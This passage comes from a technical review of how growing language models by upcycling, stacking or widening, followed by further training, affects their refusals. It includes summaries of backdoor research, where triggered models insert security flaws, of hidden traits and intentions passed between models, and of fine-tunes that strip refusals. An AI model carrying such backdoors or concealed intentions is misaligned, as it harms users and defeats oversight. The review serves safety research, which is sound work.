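Many recent models use a large number of experts, each too small to hold a copy of the whole feed-forward layer, so the developer cuts the layer's inner neurons into slices and copies those. The layer's output is a sum over its inner neurons, so with two slices, $F(x) = F_A(x) + F_B(x)$. Copying each slice twice gives four experts. If the router picks two of them, they reproduce the old layer only if one is a copy of A and the other a copy of B. Two copies of A would count $F_A(x)$ twice and leave out $F_B(x)$.

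If there are eight slices with eight copies of each, and the router picks eight experts at random, it will get one of each slice only about once in 260 tries. He et al. found that a model built this way started with a very high loss and never got back to the source model's level.

Their solution, *virtual group initialisation*, gives matching copies the same router weights. The first A and the first B share one set, and the second A and the second B share another. The router's probabilities then come in equal pairs, such as 0.3 for each copy in the first pair and 0.2 for each in the second, so the two largest always belong to one A and one B.

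The output still needs rescaling. In this example it is $0.3\,F(x)$, and the standard correction, which assumes gates of 1/4, multiplies it by 4 to give $1.2\,F(x)$. If the layer selected experts first and then applied softmax, both gates would be 1/2, and doubling the output would restore $F(x)$ exactly. Nvidia's training library supports virtual groups and weight scaling but applies softmax before selecting experts, so a developer who follows its documented method gets an approximate copy of the source model.

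### Why exact copies are slow to specialise

Copied experts eventually diverge because the router sends them different tokens, whereas copied neurons in a widened layer can stay identical. At the start, while the experts are identical and the gates add up to 1, the output is $F(x)$ whatever the router does. The router therefore gets no gradient from the prediction error, only from the load-balancing loss.

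In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) examined which experts received tokens in an upcycled model whose experts started as exact copies. When they balanced the load only across the model as a whole, the routers always selected the same two experts and hardly used most of the others. Balancing each layer separately spread the tokens across more experts but made no significant difference to performance.

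The learning rate strongly affects how far the experts move from the original layer. He and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the experts' weights and the original layer's. It stayed close to 1 when they continued training at the low learning rate used at the end of pretraining. When they raised the rate to its earlier peak, the similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the model ended with a lower loss. In *Skywork-MoE*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared several upcycled models and found that the one whose experts were most similar to one another performed worst.

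A similarity near 1 does not show that the source model's safety behaviour has survived. He and colleagues mention that the chat version of Llama 2 also has a similarity close to 1 with its base version, though post-training taught only the chat version to refuse harmful requests. A change that barely lowers the similarity can therefore be enough to add refusals, and presumably to remove them.

Wei and colleagues also noticed that routers often gave the chosen experts only slightly higher probabilities than the rest. They standardised the router's scores before applying softmax, which widened the gaps between the probabilities and lowered the loss in a test on a model with 2.5 billion parameters. They used this technique when they upcycled a dense model with 13 billion parameters into Skywork-MoE, which has 146 billion parameters and 16 experts.

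### Overwriting part of every expert

Drop-Upcycling speeds up specialisation by randomising some of the weights in each copy. Nakamura and colleagues pick a different random set of inner neurons in each expert and replace all the weights into and out of them with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the old ones. They tried randomising different shares of the neurons, and 50% worked best in the long run. Smaller shares looked promising early in training but fell behind later.

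They compared several ways of building a model with eight experts, two of them active for each token. The table gives average scores over 12 tasks in Japanese and English. The mixtures of experts were trained on 500 billion tokens, and the dense models they started from were trained on a trillion.

| Starting point | 152-million-parameter source | 1.5-billion-parameter source |
|---|---|---|
| Dense source model, not grown | 13.3 | 32.5 |
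| Mixture of experts from scratch | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with random noise added to half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies trained separately on different data, then merged | 18.5 | 38.6 |
| Copies with 50% of neurons replaced | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| Copies with 100% of neurons replaced | 18.9 | 38.9 |

The merged version combined the original dense model with three copies, which were further trained on Japanese, English and code respectively, for 100 billion tokens each. It did worse than Drop-Upcycling despite the additional training. Replacing *all* the neurons in the experts also beat exact copying at both sizes, so much of the benefit of upcycling seems to come from the attention layers and the other parts that the method doesn't replace.

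At a larger size, with 5.9 billion parameters active per token, the Drop-Upcycling model scored 44.4, compared with 40.1 for a model trained from scratch. A dense model with 13 billion parameters scored 44.5 but used almost four times as much compute as the upcycled model, excluding the compute used to train the source model. When that is included, the upcycled model used about 63% as much compute as the dense one.

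He et al. had tried replacing half of the experts' weights in a two-billion-parameter model and saw no improvement. They trained on only about 100 billion tokens, which may have been too few for the benefit to appear. They may also have chosen the weights differently from Nakamura et al., who stress that the replaced weights have to belong to the same neurons in all three matrices of an expert.

Drop-Upcycling sacrifices a good deal of the source model's function. Suppose the router picks two experts with gates of 1/2, and each expert has lost half its neurons at random. Both experts still have a given neuron with probability 1/4, and it then contributes in full. Exactly one has it with probability 1/2, and it contributes half. On average, the layer keeps

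$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

of its old output, and the random neurons add noise. This happens in every layer. If the source were a chat model, nobody could assume that its refusals were intact when training resumed. Which neurons survive would also depend on the experts chosen, so the damage would differ from one request to another.

Jiang and colleagues combined Drop-Upcycling with slicing in Marco-MoE. For one grown model, they cut each feed-forward layer of the source model into eight slices and expanded these to 232 experts. For the other, they cut each layer into four slices and expanded these to 256. Both models use eight experts per token. They also scaled up the experts' weights, which reduced sudden jumps in the training loss but left the final loss about the same. After pretraining, the larger model averaged 63.7 on English benchmarks, compared with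 63.3 for a dense four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that used more than five times as much training compute.

### How long the head start lasts

Liew and colleagues trained many small upcycled models and found that the loss follows the formula

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \log D_1} + E,$$

where $D_1$ is the number of tokens used to train the source model, $D_2$ is the number used after upcycling, and the other symbols are positive constants. A larger $D_1$ gives the grown model a lower loss to start from. It also brings the exponent of $D_2$ closer to zero, so each additional token helps less. They suggest that the copies of a heavily trained layer are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for them to become different.

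Past a certain number of tokens, training from scratch is therefore the better use of compute. Wei and colleagues looked for this point with a dense model of 0.3 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They upcycled two of its checkpoints into models with eight experts and trained others from scratch. The model trained from scratch had roughly caught up with the upcycled ones after 100 billion tokens and was ahead of all of them after 300 billion. Their rule of thumb is to upcycle when the new training budget is much smaller than the source model's, and to start from scratch when it is at least twice as large.

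The other results disagree about the break-even point. For a source model of one billion parameters, a formula from Liew and colleagues puts it at only about four billion tokens. But in experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, a model made from exact copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter source was still ahead of the one trained from scratch after 500 billion tokens. The data, learning rates and amount of source training all differed, so no single threshold is likely to hold for every developer.

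These results suggest that copies of a fully trained model might keep its safety behaviour longer than copies of an early checkpoint, because they diverge more slowly. This is only a guess based on loss curves, and even a small average change in the weights could remove refusals, as the Llama 2 comparison shows.

### Growing a model that already has experts

Some developers enlarge a model that is already a mixture of experts. Intern-S1-Pro's developers added experts, and Wang and colleagues added both layers and experts.

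As in a dense model, new layers can start with no effect if the developer sets the last matrix of the attention part and of every expert to zero. Adding experts is harder because it can change which ones the router selects. Suppose experts A and B have gates of 0.5 and 0.3, the others have less, and the layer uses two experts per token. The layer's output is $0.5A(x) + 0.3B(x)$. If the developer duplicates every expert along with its router weights, each copy gets half the old probability. The two copies of A now have the highest gates, so the output becomes $0.25A(x) + 0.25A(x) = 0.5A(x)$, and B no longer contributes, even if it was important for refusing a request.

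Selecting four experts instead of two restores the old output exactly but doubles the expert computation for each token. The developer can also preserve the output by giving the new experts such low scores that the router never selects them, but then they learn nothing until the router changes. Disturbed routing may partly explain why the loss of *InfiX-V1* recovered so slowly after its developers added experts.

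### Which copy answers a harmful request

If every expert is an exact copy of the original feed-forward layer and the gGate weights add up to 1, the converted layer gives the same output whichever experts process a token, so it keeps whatever the original layer contributed to refusals. Once training resumes, the experts and routers change, and the answer starts to depend on which experts process each token. The router in each converted layer selects experts separately for each token, so a single answer combines the work of experts that have changed in different ways.

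The experts a model uses vary with the kind of text. In the Drop-Upcycling models, some experts specialised in Japanese, English or code. Jiang and colleagues found that Spanish, French, Portuguese and Italian shared many experts in Marco-MoE, while Thai, Vietnamese, Arabic and Hebrew each used a more distinct set. A harmful request in Thai may therefore pass through experts that an English test set rarely activates. If training has weakened refusals mainly in those experts, the English refusal rate will still look normal. This is an inference from routing patterns, since neither group tested refusals by language or topic.

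Refusals may still be somewhat consistent, because all tokens pass through the same attention layers and, in the original T5 recipe, through half of the feed-forward layers too. Refusals that depend mostly on these shared layers would be less sensitive to routing. Refusals may instead become concentrated in a few experts, and some researchers use upcycling itself to make models safer, but both topics belong under alignment after growth.

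The published experiments cannot show how much of a model's refusal behaviour survives upcycling, because none of them compares refusal rates or attack success rates before and after. He and colleagues reported loss and MMLU. Komatsuzaki and colleagues measured accuracy on the pretraining task, language understanding and image classification. Nakamura and colleagues used 12 tasks covering abilities such as answering questions, translating and summarising. Jiang and colleagues tested their chat models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, translation and regional culture. The source models had also been pretrained without any safety post-training, so they would have refused few requests even before upcycling.

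Researchers could test this directly with fairly little compute by upcycling a chat model once with exact copies and once with Drop-Upcycling, then measuring refusals right after conversion and at intervals during further training. The harmful requests should include several languages and programming tasks. Researchers should also record which experts process each request, to tell whether refusals decline in general or only on certain routes.

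## What further training keeps and what it overwrites

A function-preserving growth operator guarantees that a model keeps its refusals only until the first training step, and developers who grow a model plan to train it for many thousands of steps. Studies of grown models have measured ordinary text prediction and general benchmark performance after further training, but the evidence about refusals comes from chat models that stayed the same size.

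### A grown model that forgot its old domain

The closest look at a grown model under further training comes from Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*. Lok trained a 12-layer model with 253 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then placed 36 new layers after the old ones, which brought it to 857 million parameters. Each new layer was a copy of an old layer $B_i$ behind a gate $\alpha_i$:

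$$x \mapsto x + \alpha_i B_i(x).$$

With all the gates at zero, the grown model's next-token scores exactly matched the source model's on a test batch. Lok then trained the grown model for 9,000 steps on books and, in some runs, for another 9,000 on code.

Lok tracked two quantities. The first was perplexity, a version of the prediction error. A perplexity of 26 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. The second was the number of independent ways in which the new layers could change the output. To find it, Lok calculated how all the output scores would change if one gate opened slightly, which gives a long list of numbers for each gate:

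$$J_\alpha = \left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_1} \;\Big|\; \cdots \;\Big|\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_{36}}\right].$$

A gate adds nothing new if combining the other gates' lists can reproduce its own. The number of independent lists is the *rank*. The rank was 36 right after growth, and it fell to 27, 18 and 9 when Lok disabled a quarter, half and three-quarters of the new layers. Lok also compared the lists with a random sample of the changes that the old weights could produce, and all 36 were independent of those too.

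The table shows what happened in training, with ranges over three repeats.

| Run | Weights trained | Text tested | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | new layers and gates | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 92–93 | 36 |
| Books, then code | new layers and gates | books | 28 | 437–481 | 36 |
| New text mixed with stored Wikipedia text | all | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 125–128 | 36 |

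The most dramatic rise, from 28 to 481, is on books, which the model learned only after growth. It shows that training on code overwrote something the new layers had recently learned. The other two rows show what happened to the source model's own ability.

In the first run, perplexity on Wikipedia more than tripled even though Lok had frozen every weight of the source model. The new layers sit between the old ones and the output, so once their gates open, they alter everything the old layers produce. Closing the gates again would restore the source model exactly, but it would also discard everything the new layers had learned. The third run could not be reversed this way, because training changed the old weights as well.

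All 36 directions persisted in every run, but Lok's measurement, the rank, counts the ways in which training can still change a model, not what the model currently does. In a model with a single weight, $f(x)=\theta x$, the effect of a small change in $\theta$ is $x$ whether $\theta$ is 1 or 100, so the rank would be the same for two models whose outputs differ a hundredfold. Lok proves the general version of this point. The directions also turned, and after training on code, most were nearly at right angles to those after training on books, much as unrelated directions would be. A grown model can therefore have plenty of spare capacity and still lose an old behaviour.

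Lok's setup was harsh because three-quarters of the layers were new and all of them came after the old ones. LLAMA PRO spread a few new layers among many frozen ones, and general benchmark scores barely moved. Multiple-choice scores are also less sensitive than perplexity, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

Lok used a single small source model and tested only function-preserving ways of adding layers. Lok did not train an ungrown model on the same texts for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether growth increases or reduces forgetting. Lok also did not test safety, and a base model trained on Wikipedia would have had no trained refusals to lose.

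### Harmless training wears refusals down

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, usually for one purpose. It can weaken a model's refusals even when none of the examples is harmful. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on 3,000 randomly chosen everyday instructions with answers. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

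The damage depends heavily on the fine-tuning task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 examples to teach a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters to refuse, then fine-tuned it on one harmless task at a time. The model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, 46.4% after programming, and 6.2% after judging whether film reviews were positive. The figures for mathematics and programming are much higher than those of Bach and colleagues, perhaps because 10,000 examples are much less safety training than a commercial chat model receives.

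Several rounds of training do more harm than one. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) adapted the chat version of Llama 2 to five fields in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score averages the refusal rate, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias.

| After training on | Safety score |
|---|---|
| nothing further | 91.4 |
| medicine | 78.3 |
| law | 61.5 |
| programming | 43.6 |
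| finance | 32.7 |
| science | 24.9 |

The order of the first three fields made little difference, with all six possible orders ending between 40.5 and 44.9. The absolute values need some caution. An average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74 even if the other two parts are perfect, but Bach and colleagues report about 40 on the same test for three newer chat models after fine-tuning. The two groups may have scored the test differently, so the steady decline matters more here than the exact level.

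None of these models grew, so the evidence is indirect, but much of it is closer to growth than it looks. Alssum and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Bach and colleagues in their longer experiments all used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

$$W + BA.$$

LoRA normally starts with $BA$ equal to zero, so the model's output is unchanged at first. This is the same idea as adding a layer that initially does nothing and then training only the new weights. The refusals still eroded during training, so a developer who grows a chat model with its original weights frozen cannot count on the source model's refusals surviving.

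The fine-tuning experiments used a few thousand examples, or perhaps a few million tokens, while developers often train a grown model on 100 billion or more. If harmless fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training, training on thousands of times more text will probably undo at least as much. But that text is largely ordinary documents, which may affect refusals less, token for token, than training a model to comply with instructions, though none of these experiments tested this.

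One reason for pessimism is a theory, which Bach and colleagues take from Ji and colleagues, that a chat model tends to return towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more text than safety training did. Bach and colleagues found some support for this theory, since the examples that damaged refusals most also left the model's predictions closer to those of the base model. Continued pretraining after growth also moves the model towards its pretrained behaviour, because most of the text resembles what the base model learned from.

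### Safety that starts in pretraining

A base model can pass on only what it learned in pretraining, but there is evidence that safety learned at that stage is harder to weaken. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web text. They gave each model similar chat and safety training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics and measured the attack success rate.

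| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the lowest harm score | 43.8% |
| The same, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags in harmful text | about 8% |

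The tags are special tokens that Maini and colleagues scattered through harmful passages. They also make it possible to discard continuations likely to lead to a tag when generating text, which may account for part of the last improvement. The tags had to be present from the start of training. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only during chat training, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was about 30%.

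Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe, perhaps because it had never seen harmful material and had not learned to recognise it. This suggests that clean pretraining text is no substitute for examples of how to handle harmful requests. The result is relevant to KT's filtering of web text for Mi:dm 2.0, although KT's filter was probably much less strict, since Maini and colleagues kept only the text with the lowest harm score.

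Before the mathematics training, every version of the chat model had an attack success rate near zero, so they would all have scored about the same on a refusal test. But some lost far more of their safety during the training than others. A source model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of its safety will survive further training.

The result is encouraging for grown models, but limited. Maini and colleagues tested only one model size and did not grow the model. Their fine-tuning was also short and covered one subject. After growth, a model may see trillions of tokens of ordinary web text, which could dilute the effect of the special data unless the developer keeps including some.

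### Lost knowledge or lost access

Refusals can disappear so quickly that training seems unlikely to have erased everything behind them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that much apparent forgetting leaves the knowledge intact. In their account, the model loses the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of task, which they call task alignment.

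To test how further training affects earlier knowledge, researchers used invented people, so that they knew exactly what the model could have learned. They trained a model on the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

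Zheng and colleagues tested whether the facts were gone by taking copies of the model at many points in training and briefly retraining each one on questions about half of the original people. They then asked each copy about the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for copies from the end of training. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, and the model could not have guessed thousands of birthdays, so it must have kept the facts all along.

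They found a similar pattern in safety. Training the chat version of Llama 2 on ten examples that gave it a new, wholly obedient identity lowered its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then brought the rate back to about 99%.

The restored refusal rate is consistent with hidden knowledge but does not prove it, and it is weaker evidence than the birthday result. A model could learn a simple habit of refusing from ten examples even if none of its earlier safety training remained, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test. The ten damaging examples were also designed to change the model's behaviour, unlike the harmless data in the other experiments.

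If the view holds for grown models, a developer could restore lost refusals with a little new safety training, but harmful knowledge would also survive. Maini and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training redirects or suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. If a source model learned how to help with a dangerous task and then learned to refuse, further training after growth could remove the refusal and leave the ability.

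### What replay, frozen layers and careful selection recover

Replay, the most direct remedy, mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new training. Alssum and colleagues got good results with a version that also stores the aligned model's exact scores for each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty when the model's scores on the stored safety examples drift away from the old ones:

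$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is a stored harmful request, $z$ the aligned model's scores and $f_\theta(x)$ the current model's. With only 250 stored examples, the attack success rate after mathematics training was 0.5%, compared with 66.0% without replay. After programming it was also 0.5%, with 500 stored examples. The cost was small, for example a fall in mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%.

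Some of this safety probably comes from the model being more cautious in general. In a harder test, where a tenth of the mathematics training examples were harmful, replay kept the attack success rate at 2.3%, but the model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning refused only 1.3% of these harmless requests, but it complied with most harmful ones.

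This kind of replay should suit grown models well because it compares outputs. It can use the source model's scores even though the grown model has more or wider layers, as long as both models use the same set of tokens. The penalty would be zero right after function-preserving growth and would rise only as the model drifted. However, replay is not guaranteed to work. Lok's third run included stored Wikipedia text and a term that pulled the model towards its source, yet perplexity on Wikipedia still rose nearly fivefold. This is an unfavourable case, because Lok deliberately chose conflicting training goals.

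Simply adding safety data to the training mix also gives inconsistent results. Guo and colleagues included 10% safety data in every field, but the safety score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after three fields and to 50.9 after five. Their own method estimates which directions of change in the LoRA matrices matter most for safety, then removes most of each update's component along those directions. For example, if an update were (3, 4) and the first number were the safety direction, full removal would leave (0, 4). Combined with a penalty for drift and occasional replay, this method kept the safety score at 85.2 after three fields and 81.6 after five. Average performance in the first three fields was 61.4, compared with 62.7 under unrestricted training.

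Freezing early layers requires no stored data. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their ten-example attack with the bottom six layers frozen, the model complied with 1.15% of harmful requests, compared with 99.8% when nothing was frozen. The result depends strongly on how many layers are frozen, since freezing three left the rate at 79.6%.

Whether refusals survive may depend on whether the early layers still compute the same thing, rather than on whether the original weights stay the same. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the early layers computed exactly what they had before. In the LoRA experiments, refusals eroded although all the original weights stayed frozen, but LoRA's added matrices change what a layer computes. A developer who grows a model could keep the early computation the same by putting all the new layers near the top, as Lok did, but Lok's model still lost its ability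 to predict text from its old domain. Keeping the early layers intact may help more with refusals, which depend on recognising a kind of request, than with predicting text.

Freezing layers also limits what a model can learn, which defeats much of the purpose of growing it. When Zheng and colleagues tested a model on learning corrected facts, it succeeded 62.5% of the time with no layers frozen and 51.5% with six frozen. In their test with invented people, freezing raised accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44% at best, while replaying a stored fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%.

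Another option is to leave out the most damaging training examples. Bach and colleagues calculated the size of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example pushes on the model's weights, and trained only on examples near the middle of the range. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the stages of training on four tasks in turn.

| Model | All examples | Random selection | Middle-sized gradients | Smallest gradients |
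|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Training on the examples with the smallest gradients was safest, but it lowered task scores by one or two points compared with training on examples with medium-sized gradients. Capping the size of each update helped little, so it matters which examples a developer uses.

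Bach and colleagues suggest that the worst examples are often questions with very short answers, because a chat model's usual answers are much longer. But Alssum and colleagues found that judging film reviews, which calls for one-word answers, did the least damage of their three tasks. Selecting examples by gradient may work for a reason nobody has identified yet. It also requires 51% more computation, which would cancel much or all of the computation saved by growing the model if a developer used it throughout continued pretraining.

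### Whether heavily trained source models hold on better

Growing a model helps less when the source model has already been trained heavily. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found this in more than 450 training runs that covered stacking, widening, and continued pretraining without growth. The loss followed the same kind of formula as in earlier work on upcycling, and the effect was stronger for stacking than for continued pretraining on code.

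Liew and Kato's experiments do not support the conclusion that a heavily trained model resists change and would therefore keep its behaviour, including its refusals. They measured how well the models learned the new text, and a model can learn slowly while still forgetting quickly. They also found that heavily trained source models generally had larger gradients in the second stage. They take this as a sign that the weights lie in a steep part of the loss landscape, where small changes have large effects. If anything, that suggests a more fragile model.

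The timing also differs, because Liew and Kato varied the amount of pretraining, and developers normally teach refusals afterwards. If chat models do slip back towards their pretrained behaviour, as the theory of Ji and colleagues holds, more pretraining would strengthen that tendency and make refusals *less* secure. More source training could therefore make refusals either more or less durable, and someone would have to measure the effect.

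### Unwanted traits can last as well

The training that weakens refusals may leave other traits in place. An early example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. None of the methods tested (fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning and training against deliberate attacks) reliably removed the backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models.

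Those models did not grow between training and testing, so this too is indirect evidence. But a function-preserving operator would copy a backdoor into the grown model along with everything else. One likely reason backdoors persist is that training puts no direct pressure on the triggered behaviour if the trigger never appears in the new text, and this applies after growth too. Refusals do come under direct pressure, because a lot of fine-tuning data rewards compliance with requests. A developer therefore cannot assume that a long training run has removed a backdoor just because it has changed the model's ordinary behaviour.

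Traits can also pass from one model to another through text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models. A grown model starts from its source's weights but has additional ones, so it is unclear whether the two models are similar enough for traits to pass between them in this way.

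Models can also pass on behaviour through text in less subtle ways. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a model passed on its intentions through its written reasoning, even after researchers had removed every case where it acted on them. In other experiments, a preference for a subject spread through a model's answers despite filters designed to catch it. Companies often train new models on text from older ones, so behaviour can carry over between generations without anyone choosing it.

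A grown model can inherit traits from its source model through its starting weights, and also through later training text if a developer uses the source model to write some of it. That text could bring back a trait that training has weakened. This could help safety, for instance if the text includes the source model's refusals. Forethought expects that developers can easily override narrow, noticeable behaviours with new data, but that broad attitudes and goals will be harder to change. This is a judgement about successive models in general, and Forethought cites no test on grown models.

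### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have grown a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, trained it further, and measured its refusals at each stage. Lok tracked a grown model that had no refusals to measure, and the other groups measured refusals or planted behaviours in models they had not grown.

To show whether growth makes the loss of refusals worse, the experiment would need to train the ungrown chat model on the same text as the grown one, since training alone could lower the refusal rate. It would also need to test several growth operators, because a stacked model may lose refusals before training starts. At each stage, the researchers could briefly retrain a copy on a few refusals, then test it on other kinds of harmful request and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the copy recovered quickly without refusing the harmless requests,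 that would support the idea that the safety training was still there.

Experiments should also vary the training text used after growth, because existing ones used small sets of instructions and answers, while developers mostly train grown models on ordinary documents. The evidence so far suggests that the refusal rate will most likely fall sharply unless the developer includes safety examples throughout this training. It is unknown how large the fall would be, or whether a bigger model would lose refusals faster or more slowly than the smaller model it was grown from.

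## Aligning the model after it has grown

A developer who wants a grown model to refuse harmful requests can repeat all of post-training, add the weight changes from the source model's post-training, or train some of the new parameters for safety. Repeating post-training reuses only the old data and methods. Adding the old weight changes reuses the result of that training, but works only if the grown model's weights still correspond to the source model's. Training new parameters can leave the old weights, and any refusals they produce, unchanged.

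### Repeating the post-training

Developers usually run full post-training when the source is a base model, as it was for Marco-MoE. This takes the most compute, and they have to measure refusals again.

*SafeEvo* (2026) reports that base models already contain refusal circuits, which are sets of connected components that support refusing. Safety training can build on these circuits, but it also changes them. During safety training on Llama-3-8B, the circuit's similarity to the base model's circuit gradually fell to about 0.60. Growth and continued pretraining may alter these circuits before post-training begins, so a training recipe that worked on the source model may produce different refusals in the grown one.

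### Adding the old weight changes

If post-training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, a developer can add the same 0.03 to the corresponding weight of a newer base model. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, did this for every weight at once:

$$\Theta_{\text{new chat}} = \Theta_{\text{new base}} + (\Theta_{\text{old chat}} - \Theta_{\text{old base}}).$$

Researchers took the changes that fine-tuning had made to Llama 3 and added them to the base version of Llama 3.1, with no further training. On a test of following precise instructions, the eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32.3 to 72.3, slightly above the official chat version's 71.5. The 70-billion-parameter model reached about 95% of the official version's average performance. None of the 12 benchmarks in this comparison measures refusals.

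The method can fail badly if the two base models differ too much. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, 2025) fine-tuned several checkpoints from a single pretraining run, OLMo 2 7B, on mathematics. They then added each checkpoint's weight changes to the others. The table shows the final checkpoint's scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

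| Weight changes added to the final checkpoint | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From 300,000 steps into the main pretraining stage | 19.6% |
| From 600,000 steps | 17.3% |
| From the end of that stage, at 929,000 steps | 70.3% |
| From halfway through the second, shorter stage | 77.1% |
| None, but fine-tuned directly | 75.5% |

Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes taken from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as direct fine-tuning, but changes from a distant one destroyed most of the model's ability. A developer who grows a model and trains it on hundreds of billions of tokens could easily end up with one too distant from the original for the transfer to work. The study tested mathematics, so it is unknown whether refusals would fail at the same distance.

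Some evidence suggests that copying weights from one model to another can transfer refusals. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained model into a less safe model of the same shape. They tested the result on up to 30 harmful requests per benchmark that the safe model refused and the other answered. Copying the feed-forward weights produced 17 to 27 refusals in one pair of models and 4 to 21 in the other. Copying the attention weights produced at most 10. Copying the feed-forward weights also caused unwanted caution, and one combined model refused 11 of 30 harmless requests.

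Upcycling a chat model copies its feed-forward layers, so it would copy most of what produced the refusals in this experiment. The most important block was layers 9 to 12. Depth up-scaling, as used for SOLAR, runs these layers twice when it grows a 32-layer model. This would not necessarily strengthen refusals, because Zong and colleagues found that adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals.

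### When the shapes no longer match

Widening a model changes the shape of its weight matrices, so a table of changes for a 1,024-by-3,072 matrix cannot be added to a 2,048-by-6,144 matrix until someone decides where each number should go.

For a grown model, the growth operator can supply the answer. In the earlier example, splitting a neuron with weights of 2 and 3 gave two copies with weights of 2 and 1.5. Suppose post-training changes the original neuron's weights to 2.2 and 2.8. Each copy should then receive the full incoming change of 0.2 and half the outgoing change, or −0.1. For an input of 1, the copies together produce

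$$2 \times (2.2 \times 1.4) = 6.16,$$

which is also what the post-trained neuron produces. The same reasoning works for any operator that only copies and rescales weights. In an upcycled model, for example, every expert would receive the changes made to the original feed-forward layer. Right after growth, this gives exactly the model that growing the chat version would have given. Once training resumes, the copies diverge and the correspondence becomes less reliable.

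In published transfer experiments, the two models were trained separately, which is a harder case. Such models can store similar information in different entries of their vectors, so weight changes from one may not work in the other even when their shapes match. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, added weight changes from one image model directly to another of the same shape, and average accuracy fell from 62.2% to 54.2%.

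Their solution translates the changes $\tau_A$ from model A into the coordinates of model B:

$$\hat\tau_B = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}}.$$

The matrix $R_{\text{in}}$ matches the vectors that enter a layer in the two models, and $R_{\text{out}}$ matches the gradients at its output. Both come from running a small set of examples through the models. In a test that moved changes to a wider image model, the transfer raised accuracy from 57.7% to 76.5% using 100 examples. Filling the missing entries with zeros instead lowered accuracy to 53.8%. The earlier method in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) matches activations but not gradients, and it reached 61.5%. Fine-tuning the wider model directly gave 92.9%, so the best transfer lost about half of the possible gain.

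Added layers create a different problem because they have no counterpart in the source model. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) suggests repeating the shallower model's last block until the depths match. Son and colleagues instead matched each layer to the one at the nearest relative depth, and raised accuracy from about 73% to 83% in a wider and deeper model. They tested image classification and language understanding, so their results do not show that refusals would survive.

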